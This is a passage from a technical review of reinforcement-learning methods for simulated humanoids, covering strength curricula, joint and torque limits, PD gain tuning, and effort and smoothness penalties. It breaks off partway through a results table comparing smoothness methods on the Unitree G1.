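Tao and colleagues tried training with strength limits set from the start at 60%, 50% and 40% of their original values, and at each level training usually failed to find any way of standing up. They report that training on this task typically gets stuck at kneeling. A kneeling humanoid already gets some reward for the height of its head, and a weak one is unlikely to find the rest of the movement by chance.

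The curriculum started at full strength instead. The researchers tested the policy every 20,000 steps and multiplied the torque limits by 0.95 whenever its score passed a threshold. Ten reductions lower the limits to about 60% of their original values, and eighteen to about 40%. The policy received the current strength as part of its state, and the strength varied slightly between episodes to smooth the transitions. Training ended when a stage took too long, normally about one and a half times as long as the previous one.

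Over ten runs, the final limits averaged less than 60% of the original values, and learning was about as fast as at full strength. The humanoid was therefore physically able to get up at strengths where direct training had usually failed, and that training had failed because it did not discover the movement.

Each run tended to settle on one way of getting up and then refine it, so different runs ended at different strengths. Tao and colleagues thought the motions that ended at 40–60% strength usually looked more natural than those that ended above 70%, though they call this a subjective observation.

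The curriculum removed the most violent movements but did not make the humanoid slow. To slow it down, the researchers trained another policy to imitate the weak character's motion at 20% to 80% of its original speed. When they skipped the curriculum and slowed the strong character's motion, the humanoid could not get up at low speeds. This makes sense because a movement that depends on momentum passes through positions in which the body would fall if it stopped. The weak character's motions relied less on momentum, and the humanoid could pause at many points, especially early in the movement.

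Tao and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of changing the reward. Without the curriculum, a penalty on energy use had minimal effect. A penalty on joint speed had a negligible effect at small weights and made training unstable at large ones. Changing the weights gradually during training didn't clearly help either. These results are for one task and one learning algorithm, so they don't show that penalties fail in general.

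In a further experiment, the humanoid still learned to get up with its left elbow and right knee locked, as if in casts. It used its free limbs to gain momentum and the stiff ones for balance. Restricting some joints can therefore lead to more vigorous movement in others.

It is not obvious how to use such a curriculum for Meta Motivo, because its pre-training has no single task with a success threshold that could trigger the next reduction. Meta Motivo may also need a curriculum less, because most of its episodes start from a recorded human pose, so the policy gets experience of standing even if it hasn't yet learned to get up.

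### How tight to set the limits

The return is a poor guide for setting joint ranges and strength limits. If the reward depends only on how the body moves, loosening a limit can never lower the best possible return, because the body can still make every motion it could make before. A designer who tunes the limits for the highest return will therefore tend to produce a very strong, very flexible humanoid.

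Anatomy is a reasonable starting point for joint ranges, which can then be checked against motion capture. If ordinary recordings of walking or sitting contain angles outside a joint's range, the range is probably too tight. Other signs of a tight range are a joint that rests on its stop during movements where a person's would not, and a tracking policy whose errors are concentrated at one joint. Elbows or knees that bend the wrong way show that a range is too loose. If a joint often goes several degrees past its limit, either the stop is too soft or the motor is too strong. MuJoCo's documentation also recommends against ranges so narrow that both ends push at once. If a joint shouldn't move, it is better to remove it.

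The poses that a task requires set the minimum torque limits. Tao's humanoid weighs about 376 N, so with 20 Nm at each ankle it can hold its centre of mass roughly 11 cm in front of its ankles (40 Nm / 376 N ≈ 0.106 m). At half strength it can manage only about 5 cm. Training cannot make it hold a pose that requires more torque than its joints can produce. Published human values give a sensible maximum, and the designer can lower the limits from there in small steps, keeping the weakest body that still does the task.

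Limits that are too loose can cause leaps where a person would step or push, joint speeds far above those in recordings, and an unstable simulation. When limits are too tight, training often stalls at a half-finished posture such as kneeling, and recovers when the designer raises them. Motors that stay at their limits while the body barely moves also suggest that the limits are too tight, while motors that reach their limits only during rapid movements are more likely to be strong enough.

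Strength limits are much harder to set for a general-purpose controller, because they have to allow for its most demanding task. Meta Motivo's tasks include jumping and handstands as well as standing still with the arms raised. The legs need enough strength to jump, and they still have that strength when the task is only to stand.

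## Choosing between torque commands and PD targets, and setting the gains

Joint ranges and torque limits set what the body can do. The designer also has to choose whether the policy commands the torque at each joint directly or commands a target angle, which a PD controller converts to torque. This choice can change the movements that training produces, even with the same body and reward.

### The PD law

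A PD controller computes the torque τ at a joint as

τ = kp(q* − q) − kd q̇,

where q* is the target angle, q the current angle and q̇ the angular velocity. The first term is the controller's spring, and the stiffness kp sets how hard it pulls per radian of error. The second is its damper, with a resistance that grows with speed. It has no target velocity, which *GaitSpan* (2026), on humanoid walking and running, describes as common practice. The damper therefore resists all movement, including movement towards the target.

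Take a joint that moves a limb with an inertia I of 0.5 kg·m², and set kp to 200 Nm/rad. If no other forces act, the limb behaves like a weight on a spring, with a natural frequency of

ωₙ = √(kp/I) = √(200/0.5) = 20 rad/s,

or about 3.2 swings per second. Critical damping, the smallest amount that prevents the limb from overshooting, is

kd = 2√(kp·I) = 20 Nm·s/rad.

If the target jumps by 1 rad (57°), the controller computes a torque of 200 Nm, which a 100 Nm torque limit cuts in half. If the policy acts 30 times a second, the next target arrives 33 milliseconds later, when the joint has turned only about 0.11 rad.

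The joint therefore rarely reaches its target before the target moves. Even with a constant target, it may stop short. If gravity exerts a torque of 40 Nm on the joint, the spring balances it only at an error of 40/200 = 0.2 rad, so the policy has to set the target 0.2 rad past the desired angle. Similarly, at 5 rad/s the damper resists with 100 Nm, so the target has to stay 0.5 rad ahead of the joint to maintain that speed.

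The target is a control signal that produces a torque, and a policy learns to set it by trial and error. Ha, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives*, make the same point when they distinguish these policies from traditional position control, in which a robot tracks a planned path with high gains. A designer who plots targets against joint angles should therefore expect a gap between them, and a large gap is not necessarily a fault.

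### Rapid commands and high gains

A PD controller smooths rapid commands because the spring is too soft to move the limb far before the target changes again. At 30 commands a second, the target can alternate at most 15 cycles a second. If the target in the example alternates at this rate between 0.2 rad above and 0.2 rad below the limb's resting angle, the limb moves only about 5% as far as the target, or roughly half a degree each way.

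High gains undo the smoothing. With 16 times the stiffness (3,200 Nm/rad) and critical damping, the natural frequency rises to 80 rad/s and the limb follows about half of the same alternation, provided the torque stays within its limit. In practice the commanded torque often exceeds that limit, because an error of only 1.8° is enough to command the full 100 Nm. Larger swings therefore lead to bang-bang control of the torque, even though the policy commands angles.

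With direct torque commands, the limb's inertia smooths out rapid changes in torque, but nothing opposes slow ones. A constant torque of 10 Nm turns the same limb by 0.9 rad in 0.3 seconds and keeps accelerating it. A constant PD target 0.05 rad away initially produces the same 10 Nm, but the limb comes to rest at the target. Early in training, when commands are nearly random, small targets therefore leave a humanoid roughly in its starting posture, while small torques let it collapse.

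### Action scaling

Neural networks learn most easily when their outputs are of similar size, so designers convert each output into an angle with an offset and a scale. *Fiatlux* (2026), a simulated test in which a humanoid climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, has a simple version:

target = standing pose + 0.5 × action,

with each action between −1 and 1. An action of zero commands the standing pose, and the largest action moves the target 0.5 rad (29°) from it.

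The scale matters as much as the stiffness because together they limit both the torque the policy can request and the joint's speed. With kp = 200 and a scale of 0.5, a joint in its standing pose can receive at most 100 Nm. If no other forces act on the example joint, no sequence of targets within 0.5 rad of the pose can move it faster than 2 × 0.5 × ωₙ/e, or about 7.4 rad/s. Cutting the stiffness to a quarter, while keeping critical damping, halves this speed limit. On a whole body the speed limit is looser because gravity and the other limbs also move the joint.

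A single scale for every joint treats a wrist like a hip. A widely used alternative comes from *BeyondMimic* (2025), which describes a method for training humanoid robots on recorded motion. It sets the scale at each joint to

0.25 × (torque limit)/kp.

An action of 1 then commands a quarter of the joint's maximum torque when the joint is in its default pose, so random exploration pushes each joint in proportion to its strength. For the example joint, the scale is 0.125 rad, or about 7°.

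Other designers derive the scale from the joint range. In *Humanoid Horizon* (2026), the targets for elbows and knees cover a range shrunk by a factor of 0.7, while those for ball joints such as the hip can extend to 1.2 times the largest joint limit. Targets beyond the limit are reasonable because the motor may need to push hard when the joint is near the end of its range. But with this scaling, an action of zero commands the middle of the range, which need not be a natural posture. In Tao's humanoid, the middle of the knee's range is a 79° bend.

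When the policy has a recording to follow, the offset can be the recorded pose at that moment, so the policy learns only corrections. This is not possible for a policy that has only a task reward.

### Control rate

A lower control rate gives the policy fewer chances to jitter but also makes it react later to a stumble. The PD controller still reacts between policy actions, because the simulator usually recomputes its torque at every physics step. In *Fiatlux*, the policy runs at 50 Hz and the controller at 200 Hz. A torque command usually stays constant until the next one, so Ha and colleagues say that torque policies need to run faster, for example at 1,000 Hz, compared with 50 Hz for PD targets.

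That figure now looks too high. Kim, Berseth and colleagues (2023) ran torque policies on a 100 kg humanoid at 250, 125 and 62.5 Hz, and the reward did not drop at the lower rates (*Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots*). Reda and colleagues found that the simulated humanoid in a standard set of torque-controlled tasks learned best when it repeated each action three or four times. They report a policy rate of 60 Hz, so the humanoid made only 15 to 20 decisions a second.

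The best evidence on jitter comes from a robot arm. In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained reaching policies in simulation with many combinations of gains and ran them on the real arm. When the policies ran at 100 Hz, 21.8% of runs ended in vibration, compared with 5.0% at 10 Hz. Most of the improvement came between 50 and 20 Hz. An arm bolted to a table can wait a tenth of a second between decisions, but a humanoid that is about to fall may not be able to.

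### Comparisons of torques and targets up to 2023

The preference for PD targets owes much to an early experiment. Peng and van de Panne (2016), in *Learning Locomotion Skills Using DeepRL*, trained a biped, a raptor and a dog, all confined to a vertical plane, to imitate reference motions. They compared torques, target velocities, target angles and the activation of simulated muscles. Each policy acted at 60 Hz and trained on about six days of simulated time. The scores below run from 0 to 1, the highest return possible:

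| Motion | Torques | Target velocities | Target angles | Muscles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped, walking | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Biped, running | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Raptor, running (keyframed) | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Dog, bounding | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Dog, rearing up | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

Policies that output target angles performed best or nearly best on all seven motions tested, and they learned fastest on five. Their advantage over torque policies was largest for the more complex bodies.

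Peng and van de Panne judged the muscle-driven motion the most natural, although the muscle-driven policies learned slowly and needed about 50 hours of tuning for each motion. The reward did not measure naturalness, only closeness to the reference. The dog with torque commands jittered, yet coped surprisingly well with bumpy ground. They suspected that the jitter kept its trunk from touching the ground long enough to count as a fall, which would mean the policy was exploiting the simulation's rule for detecting falls.

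All of these policies had a motion to imitate. Reda and colleagues tested PD targets on walking tasks without one, using TD3. The targets often gave faster learning at first, but training sometimes settled on a lower return than with torques. One reason was that the reward included a bonus for every timestep without a fall, which a policy could collect by holding its targets constant and standing still. A two-legged walker was especially prone to this, and it walked only after the researchers started its training from a wider variety of poses. They concluded that PD targets have only a limited advantage when there is nothing to imitate, but noted that these tasks had been designed around torque commands.

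Kim and colleagues favoured torque commands, arguing that PD gains largely predetermine a robot's behaviour. They trained a simulated version of TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 m tall, to squat, walk and run. With PD targets, they tried four stiffness levels and four amounts of exploration noise. The robot never learned to walk at the highest stiffness. A quarter or an eighth of that stiffness worked for squatting and walking but not for running, which needed half the highest stiffness. Torque policies learned all three tasks with the same settings, which also worked for walking on Atlas, a humanoid of similar size.

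The researchers then put a box 1 cm high in front of the trained walkers, none of which had met an obstacle. They ran 25 trials at different speeds:

| Stiffness, as a fraction of the highest | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 | 1/128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials without a fall | 15 | 18 | 22 | 22 | 25 |

The torque policy never fell either. At 1/128 of the original stiffness, the spring barely responds to the joint's own movement, so a target acts almost like a torque command. The result is therefore better evidence for soft joints than for torque commands as such. It is also weak evidence of which gait a reward favours, because the policies earned much of their reward by imitating a reference motion.

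### Evidence since then

Bronars and colleagues tested whether gains predetermine behaviour. They trained a policy with soft gains to resist pushes, using a reward that fell steeply as it moved away from a target pose, and it behaved stiffly. They then trained a policy with stiff gains, using a more forgiving reward and a penalty on changes in command, and it gave way softly when pushed.

A short calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose that a disturbance moves the joint by a small angle δ, and the policy responds by moving the target by sδ. The spring torque changes by

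kp(sδ − δ) = −kp(1 − s)δ,

so the joint behaves as if its stiffness were kp(1 − s). With kp = 200, a policy that moves the target half as far in the same direction (s = 0.5) makes the joint feel like 100 Nm/rad. One that moves the target equally far in the opposite direction (s = −1) makes it feel like 400. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) builds on the same idea by restricting how sharply the policy may respond, in order to keep a humanoid soft. The policy can only respond when it acts, however. In the first milliseconds after a foot hits an obstacle, the joint has the stiffness that the designer set, which may be why gains mattered so much in Kim's obstacle test.

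Bronars and colleagues also trained policies from scratch on seven tasks, varying the gains more than a hundredfold. Six tasks involved robot arms or hands, and one was walking at a commanded speed on the Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.2 m tall. For each set of gains, they retuned the action scale and the pose or previous target that the action was added to. They found a successful policy in every case, and the policies learned about equally fast. The result was weakest for the G1 with soft, lightly damped joints, where they found only one setting that worked, and it worked only marginally.

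This makes Kim's claim look too strong. Kim and colleagues varied the stiffness and the noise, but a stiffness that fails with one action scale may work with another. However, the two studies used different robots, and the newer one measured success rather than whether the gait looked the same at every gain.

Gains seem to matter even less when the policy has a recording to follow. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman (2026), in *What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?*, trained the G1 on about 11,000 recorded motions and tested it in simulation on 1,024 others. Switching to generally stiffer gains and a single action scale raised the error in the body's overall orientation by 8% but lowered the error in joint angles by 3%. No policy fell with either set of gains.

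Contact forces are more sensitive to these choices. *ImpedanceMimic* (Jammot and Özdil, 2026) extended the 2016 comparison to models of 129 people, with 20 hours of motion and measurements of how hard each foot pressed on the ground. In its main method, the policy chooses each joint's target, stiffness and damping at every control step, and can set the stiffness between 0.29 and 3.5 times its nominal value. This reproduced both the motion and the forces better than fixed gains, torques or muscles did.

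They trace the problem with fixed gains to two limits. A joint that supports the body needs enough stiffness to produce the required torque with the available range of targets, so kp must be at least the largest required torque divided by the action scale. A limb swinging freely has little inertia, and if the simulator applies damping only once per physics step, too much damping reverses the limb's motion instead of slowing it. The limit is

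kd < 2I/h,

where h is the length of a physics step. At 450 steps a second, the example limb could tolerate a kd of up to 450. A 0.4 kg hand turning at the wrist could tolerate only about 2.3, so the value of 20 that suits the limb would make the hand vibrate violently. Simulators can avoid this limit by calculating the damping from the velocity at the end of the step.

Such vibration can look like a fault in the reward. To find the cause, a designer can hold all the targets constant and lift the body off the floor. If a joint still vibrates, the gains or the physics step are causing it. If it settles, the vibration depends on the policy, as in the arm experiments, where the controller was stable under smooth commands.

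Letting a policy choose its own gains is harder to recommend when it has only a task reward, because it could use the extra freedom in any way that raises the return. In Jammot and Özdil's experiments, recorded motions and forces determined how the policy used that freedom.

### A procedure for setting the gains

Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ZEST*, describe a procedure that replaces much of the trial and error. ZEST is a method from the RAI Institute and Boston Dynamics for training robots to imitate recorded motion, and they used it on Atlas, the G1 and a four-legged robot. The steps are:

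1. Estimate the inertia I that the motor adds at each joint. As *HumanX* (2026) spells out, this is the inertia of the motor's rotor multiplied by the square of the gear ratio. A rotor of 0.0005 kg·m² behind a 10:1 gearbox counts as 0.05 kg·m². Where a linkage drives the joint, as at Atlas's knees and ankles, the value changes with the pose, so calculate it for one typical pose and keep it fixed.
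2. Choose a natural frequency ωₙ. It should be high enough for the joint to respond quickly, but not so high that the robot becomes unreliable or the simulation needs very short physics steps.
3. Set kp = Iωₙ² and kd = 2Iωₙ, which gives critical damping.
4. Choose an action scale for each joint. Joints that need a lot of extra torque, such as hips and knees, get larger scales than the head and wrists.
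5. Use the same gains in the simulation and on the robot.

The main difficulty is that step 1 leaves out the limb's inertia. *BeyondMimic* uses the same formulas with a natural frequency of 10 Hz, but doubles the damping because the motor's inertia underestimates the total. Suppose the example joint's 0.5 kg·m² consists of 0.05 from the motor and 0.45 from the limb. The *BeyondMimic* recipe gives a kp of about 197 and a kd of about 12.6. With the full inertia, the joint's natural frequency is then 3.2 Hz and its damping is 0.63 times the critical value, so the nominally stiff, heavily damped joint is fairly soft and overshoots slightly.

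This helps explain why published settings differ so much. *Push the Limit* (2026), on a sprinting humanoid, gives 2–5 Hz and 0.5–0.707 times critical damping for the legs and waist, close to what the *BeyondMimic* recipe produces in this example. *Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) adds the limb's inertia to the motor's from the start and chooses a low frequency. Its robot has low gear ratios, and stiff gains can make its motors flex in ways the simulation doesn't model.

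A humanoid that exists only in simulation may have no motor inertia to measure. Jammot and Özdil use the inertia each joint has to move when the body is at rest, and the same approach would suit a body like Meta Motivo's. The designer can then check the damping against 2I/h at the joints with the least inertia, and check that the stiffness and action scale allow enough torque to hold the most demanding pose.

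When training fails, the symptoms often indicate which way the gains are wrong. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises earlier work reporting that too much stiffness or too little damping makes learning unstable, and that too much damping keeps a robot from reaching its commanded speed. The action scale should change along with the stiffness. Otherwise, doubling kp also doubles the torque from each random action, and it is unclear which change affected training.

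### What the choice leaves to the reward

On Atlas, the ZEST policies walked with nearly straight knees and rolled from heel to toe. Sleiman and colleagues credit the recorded motion, the penalties on abrupt movement, and gains that made the joints responsive without being too stiff, but they did not test the gains separately. Of all their variations, the worst results came from policies that chose targets from scratch instead of correcting a recorded pose. This result, too, is about how easily a policy learns, because training started from recorded poses, where an untrained policy's small outputs put the targets far from the joints' current positions and produced large torques.

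A reward that depends only on the body's motion is indifferent to how the controller calculated the torques. Bronars and colleagues use a formula that makes the equivalence explicit. To produce a torque τ, set the target to

q* = q + (τ + kd q̇)/kp.

In one study, researchers recorded movements under torque control and converted them into PD targets for many different gains. The replayed movements succeeded more than 90% of the time, even at only 20 commands a second. A strange gait that a policy discovers with torque commands is therefore usually possible with PD targets too, and earns the same reward. The exceptions are gaits that need faster commands than the control rate allows or targets outside the permitted range, where the control space limits speed or strength.

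The choice between torque commands and PD targets changes which motions training is likely to find. Ha and colleagues report that the standard MuJoCo humanoid, which takes torque commands, often learns to glide forward with its joints oscillating rapidly. Soft PD targets make it harder to find such a gait by chance and easier to find a way to stand still. But the TD3 policies on Meta Motivo's humanoid used PD targets and still moved unnaturally.

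If the reward penalises large commands, the choice between torque commands and PD targets can change how motions rank. With torque commands, the penalty falls on effort. With PD targets, the same penalty can fall on a relaxed arm that hangs far from the default pose but miss a stiff joint that is straining close to that pose.

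## Adding penalties for effort and abrupt movement

A designer can also discourage strain and jitter by adding penalties to the reward. An effort penalty subtracts reward for large commands, torques or mechanical power, and a smoothness penalty subtracts it for abrupt changes in commands or joint velocities. A violent movement still increases the total reward if it earns more task reward than the penalties subtract. A penalty's effect depends on the quantity it measures, its size relative to the task reward, and how else the policy could reduce it.

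### Common penalties and their loopholes

In the formulas below, a is the command at a joint, τ the torque, q̇ the joint's velocity and q̈ its acceleration. At every step, each penalty is the sum over all joints, multiplied by a weight.

| Penalty | Formula | What it suppresses | An unnatural way to keep it low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared command | Σ a² | Strong effort (torque commands) or poses far from the default (PD targets) | Keep every joint near its default angle |
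| Squared torque | Σ τ² | Straining, including holding a tiring pose | Rest joints against their stops |
| Mechanical power | Σ abs(τq̇) | Fast movement under load | Hold a deep crouch |
| Change in command | Σ (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² | Jitter and bang-bang control | Make fast movements smoothly |
| Joint acceleration | Σ q̈² | Sudden starts, stops and impacts | Shuffle or glide at a steady speed |

Standing still in the default pose keeps all five low.

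LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions*, a guide to training legged robots, recommends penalising squared torque for energy efficiency and the squared change in command for smoothness. But squared torque and mechanical power can differ a lot. Suppose a humanoid weighing 376 N, like the one Tao's group used, stands with its knees bent so that they are 10 cm in front of the line of its weight. Each knee then needs roughly 19 Nm to keep the body up. A squared-torque penalty applies at every step, while a power penalty is zero because the knees aren't turning. A person's thigh muscles would use energy the whole time, so a power penalty allows a crouch that a person would find tiring.

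Some rewards include both kinds of penalty. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) reprints the humanoid reward from Isaac Gym, a widely used simulator. That reward includes a squared-command penalty and an "electricity" penalty, which multiplies each command by the joint's velocity. It also penalises any joint in the outermost 2% of its range. This would move a drifting joint, like the waist of Bora's robot, off its stop, but the joint could still rest at 97% of its range without triggering the penalty.

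When gravity is negligible, effort penalties discourage fast movement. Turning a limb through the same angle in half the time takes four times the torque, so the total mechanical work rises fourfold. The total squared torque rises eightfold, because the squared torque is sixteen times larger but lasts half as long. Gravity can reverse this incentive. A crouching humanoid incurs a penalty for its knee torque at every time step, so springing up may incur a smaller total penalty than rising slowly.

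Penalties on the squared change in command work very well against jitter. At 30 commands a second, bang-bang control that flips a command between −1 and 1 at every step incurs a penalty of 4 per joint per step. A smooth swing over the same range, once a second, incurs about 0.02, which is some 180 times smaller. A weight that removes the jitter may therefore barely affect a fast, regular gait. The weight also has to change with the control rate. Doubling the rate halves each change in a smooth swing, so the penalty per step falls to a quarter and the penalty per second to half.

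This may be why *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* treats oscillation and violent movement separately, using smoothness regularisation for the first and an implicit speed limit for the second. Its controllers learned to get up without human recordings.

The published weights look arbitrary because the quantities have different units. *AnyBody* (2026), on humanoids that follow target positions for parts of the body, uses weights of 0.1 for the squared change in command, 10⁻⁵ for squared torque and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ for squared acceleration. If 20 joints each change their command by 0.2, apply 20 Nm and accelerate at 100 rad/s², the three penalties are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.05 per step. For writing tasks, one reward term, for the position of the tracked body parts, can reach 12 per step, so doubling all three penalties would reduce the reward by less than 2% of that maximum.

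Weights this small can be enough when the task reward already specifies where the body should go, since the penalties then only have to remove jitter. *BeyondMimic* also penalises changes in command, even though its policies imitate recorded motion. Penalties matter much more for a task-only policy, because they may be the only part of the reward that distinguishes a calm gait from a violent one.

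### Subtracting a penalty or multiplying by it

The simplest way to include a penalty is to subtract it from the task reward. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares several humanoid running rewards of this kind. The version used with MuJoCo gives 5 per step for staying up and 0.25 per unit of speed, and subtracts 0.1 times the squared command. If speed is in metres per second, running at 4 m/s gives only 1 more per step than standing still, before subtracting the penalty for the extra effort.

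ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, from a package of simulated robot tasks, has a running reward with a larger bonus for speed. Apart from an overall scale, it is

r = 5 + 1.25v − 0.1 Σ a²,

where v is the forward speed. The humanoid has 21 joints, so if commands run from −1 to 1, full effort everywhere costs 2.1. Standing still with little effort earns about 5, while running at 2 m/s with full effort earns 5.4. A policy that has learned to stand therefore has little to gain from a risky first attempt at running, especially since a fall ends the episode and with it the 5 points per step.

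Once the humanoid can run, the same formula encourages it to use a lot of effort to go faster. An extra metre per second adds 1.25 to the reward, enough to offset the penalty for taking 12 of the 21 joints from zero to full command. A larger weight on effort would discourage this but would also make standing still more attractive. In *REvolve* (2024), the humanoid receives 15 for staying up and loses 0.05 times the squared command, so 20 joints at full command would reduce its reward by just 1. A penalty this small can affect little more than the choice between gaits that would otherwise receive almost the same reward.

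Multiplying the task reward by an effort factor avoids some of these problems. The humanoid tasks in dm_control, the package that also supplied the starting point for Meta Motivo's joint settings, use this form. *GPU-Accelerated Robotic Simulation for Distributed Reinforcement Learning* describes the reward as a product of speed and two coefficients, one for the size of the commands and one for how upright the humanoid is. ManiSkill's code, adapted from dm_control, gives the effort factor as

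(4 + c)/5,

where c is the average of 1 − a² over the joints. It equals 1 when all commands are zero and 0 when all are at their limits. The factor can be rewritten as 1 − 0.2 × (the average of a²). Full effort at every joint therefore costs 20% of the reward, half-strength commands cost 5%, and a single joint at full command costs about 1%.

If the reward rises in proportion to speed, going from no effort to full effort increases the reward whenever it makes the humanoid more than 25% faster. If standing still scores zero for speed, the product is also zero, so a policy gets no reward for saving effort by standing still. However, ManiSkill's own walking task averages the product with a constant 1 for staying up. A humanoid that stands still then gets half the maximum reward, and full effort reduces the reward by at most 10%.

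The penalty's 20% ceiling is also too low to remove the incentive to hurry. With Meta Motivo's discount factor, reaching a rewarding pose half a second sooner raises the discounted return by 35%. Even if every joint stays at full command for the rest of the episode, which cuts the return by 20%, hurrying still yields a net gain of about 8% (1.35 × 0.8 = 1.08).

The actual net gain could be larger. In that example, the humanoid receives no reward until it reaches the pose, so a 20% penalty takes nothing away before then. A policy that lunges at full strength and relaxes on arrival keeps the entire 35%.

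Subtracting the effort penalty lowers the lunge's return, but not always enough to make a careful movement score higher. Suppose the penalty at each step is 0.2 times the average squared command. A lunge at full strength reaches the pose at step 30, a careful movement at half strength reaches it at step 45, and neither needs any effort afterwards. Their discounted returns are 22.7 and 18.7, so the lunge still scores 22% higher. The careful movement scores higher only if the penalty weight is raised from 0.2 to above about 0.47. At that weight, any pose that takes half-strength commands to hold loses 12% of its reward, which could lead a policy to avoid demanding poses.

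Designers can make the multiplying factor stricter. MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot*, which documents a similar set of tasks, uses exp(−k × the average of a²). With k = 1, full effort reduces the reward by 63%. MotrixLab also multiplies the reward by terms that keep the head, torso and pelvis facing the direction of travel, the pelvis level and the feet no more than 0.3 m off the ground. These terms would penalise a sideways skip like the one Merel's group saw, but only the effort factor discourages the arms from flailing.

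*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020) instead treats the humanoid's running reward and its command penalty as separate objectives. This avoids putting both on one scale, but someone still has to decide how much speed to give up for a calmer gait.

### Penalties in Meta Motivo's tasks

Meta Motivo's rewards penalise large commands for locomotion, standing, raising the arms, rotating and doing a handstand. Tirinzoni and colleagues describe the penalty in words, without a formula.

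If the penalty has dm_control's form, we can use TD3's scores to estimate the most effort it could have used. A policy that used full command throughout could score at most 240 out of 300. TD3 averaged 251 on locomotion tasks with the head high, so its average squared command was at most about 0.82. That still allows typical commands of 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1, so a high score under such a penalty is not evidence of gentle control.

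TD3 may have moved unnaturally under these rewards because the penalty was too weak, or because the odd movements didn't need large commands. Tirinzoni and colleagues didn't vary the penalty's weight, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Meta Motivo does not use the penalty when it selects a behaviour. For each task, it uses a sample of states and their rewards to compute a latent vector, a list of numbers that determines the policy's behaviour. The states contain no commands, so a penalty on large commands cannot influence the vector. Tirinzoni and colleagues say they rely entirely on the regularised pre-training to avoid high-speed movements. The policy trained with the penalty was therefore the less natural of the two, but they differed in too many other ways for this comparison to test the penalty.

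### Limiting how sharply a policy responds

Jitter often arises because a small change in the state causes a large change in the command. The command moves the joint, which changes the state again, and the joint begins to shake. Chen, He and colleagues addressed this in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2024) by limiting the policy's sensitivity to its input. A function f is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L such that

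‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for any two inputs x and y. With L = 2, for example, a change of 0.1 in the input can change the output by at most 0.2.

In practice, training adds a gradient penalty to the objective. *DAMP* (2026), a later method for humanoid walking, writes it as the average of

‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖²

over states and commands collected in training. Here π(a|s) is the probability density of command a in state s, and ∇ₛ is the gradient with respect to the state. The formula is easier to interpret for a single command that depends on a single state variable. If the policy draws the command from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ, the average is

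μ′(s)²/σ².

The penalty therefore grows with the squared slope of the policy. But if training can adjust σ, it can reduce the penalty without making the mean command any smoother, because doubling σ cuts the penalty to a quarter.

An ordinary smoothness penalty affects the policy only through the reward, so the algorithm must learn by trial and error which commands reduce the penalty. With the gradient penalty, the algorithm can directly calculate the effect on every weight in the network. Chen and colleagues say the gradient penalty takes only a few lines of code, and they used it on four humanoid robots: two from Fourier, the Berkeley Humanoid and the Unitree H1. They report that it effectively replaces smoothing rewards and low-pass filters, which remove rapid changes from the commands after the policy produces them.

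Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trace abrupt torques to simulators that let motors respond instantly and without torque limits. Because the gradient penalty takes extra memory to calculate, they instead use spectral normalisation, which rescales each layer's weights to limit how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. Multiplying the layers' limits gives a limit for the whole network, as long as the activation functions between them don't magnify changes either.

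A smooth policy can still produce jittery commands if its input is noisy. *LipsNet++* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies noisy observations and non-smooth policies as the two fundamental causes of fluctuating commands. It combines a filter on the input with a limit on how sensitive the policy is to changes in that input. Meta Motivo's simulator supplies the exact state, so sensor noise can't explain any jitter there.

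Limiting how sensitive the commands are to the humanoid's state still allows fast movement, because the state changes quickly when the humanoid runs and the commands can change quickly with it. The limit also allows a constant command, which has zero slope. If the limit is too strict, the policy can't react sharply enough to a stumble. *DAMP* combines the gradient penalty with a reward based on human motion data, so the penalty only has to make the control smooth, while the data help determine the gait.

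Most of these methods apply one limit to every part of the state. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* argues for limits that depend on the task, because a humanoid may need to react strongly to a disturbance in one direction and give way in another.

### Setting limits instead of prices

Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues object to smoothness penalties because training can trade smoothness for task reward. In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), they point out that this gets worse on difficult ground, where staying on course becomes harder and the task terms outweigh a penalty with a fixed weight. Their method, DeCap, sets limits on physical quantities, with much tighter ones for the arms than for the legs and waist:

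| Quantity | Arms | Legs and waist |
|---|---|---|
| Change in command (rad/s) | 5 | 20 |
| Joint acceleration (rad/s²) | 20 | 600 |
| Joint torque (Nm) | 4 | 20 |
| Joint velocity (rad/s) | 1.5 | 10 |

DeCap enforces the limits by reducing the return. At each step it calculates a probability δ of ending the episode, which is zero as long as every quantity stays below 70% of its limit, and multiplies all later rewards by 1 − δ. For a quantity at 85% of its limit, δ is 0.375 for an arm joint and about 0.19 for a leg joint, so one such step in the arm removes more than a third of the future return. At the limit, δ is 0.5 for an arm joint and 0.25 for a leg joint, and it rises beyond that point. A policy can still exceed a limit, but few movements would earn enough reward to make up for the loss.

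The researchers compared DeCap with other methods on a simulated Unitree G1 walking on flat ground. The results for the arms, where lower is smoother, were:

| Method | Change in command | Joint acceleration | Joint velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
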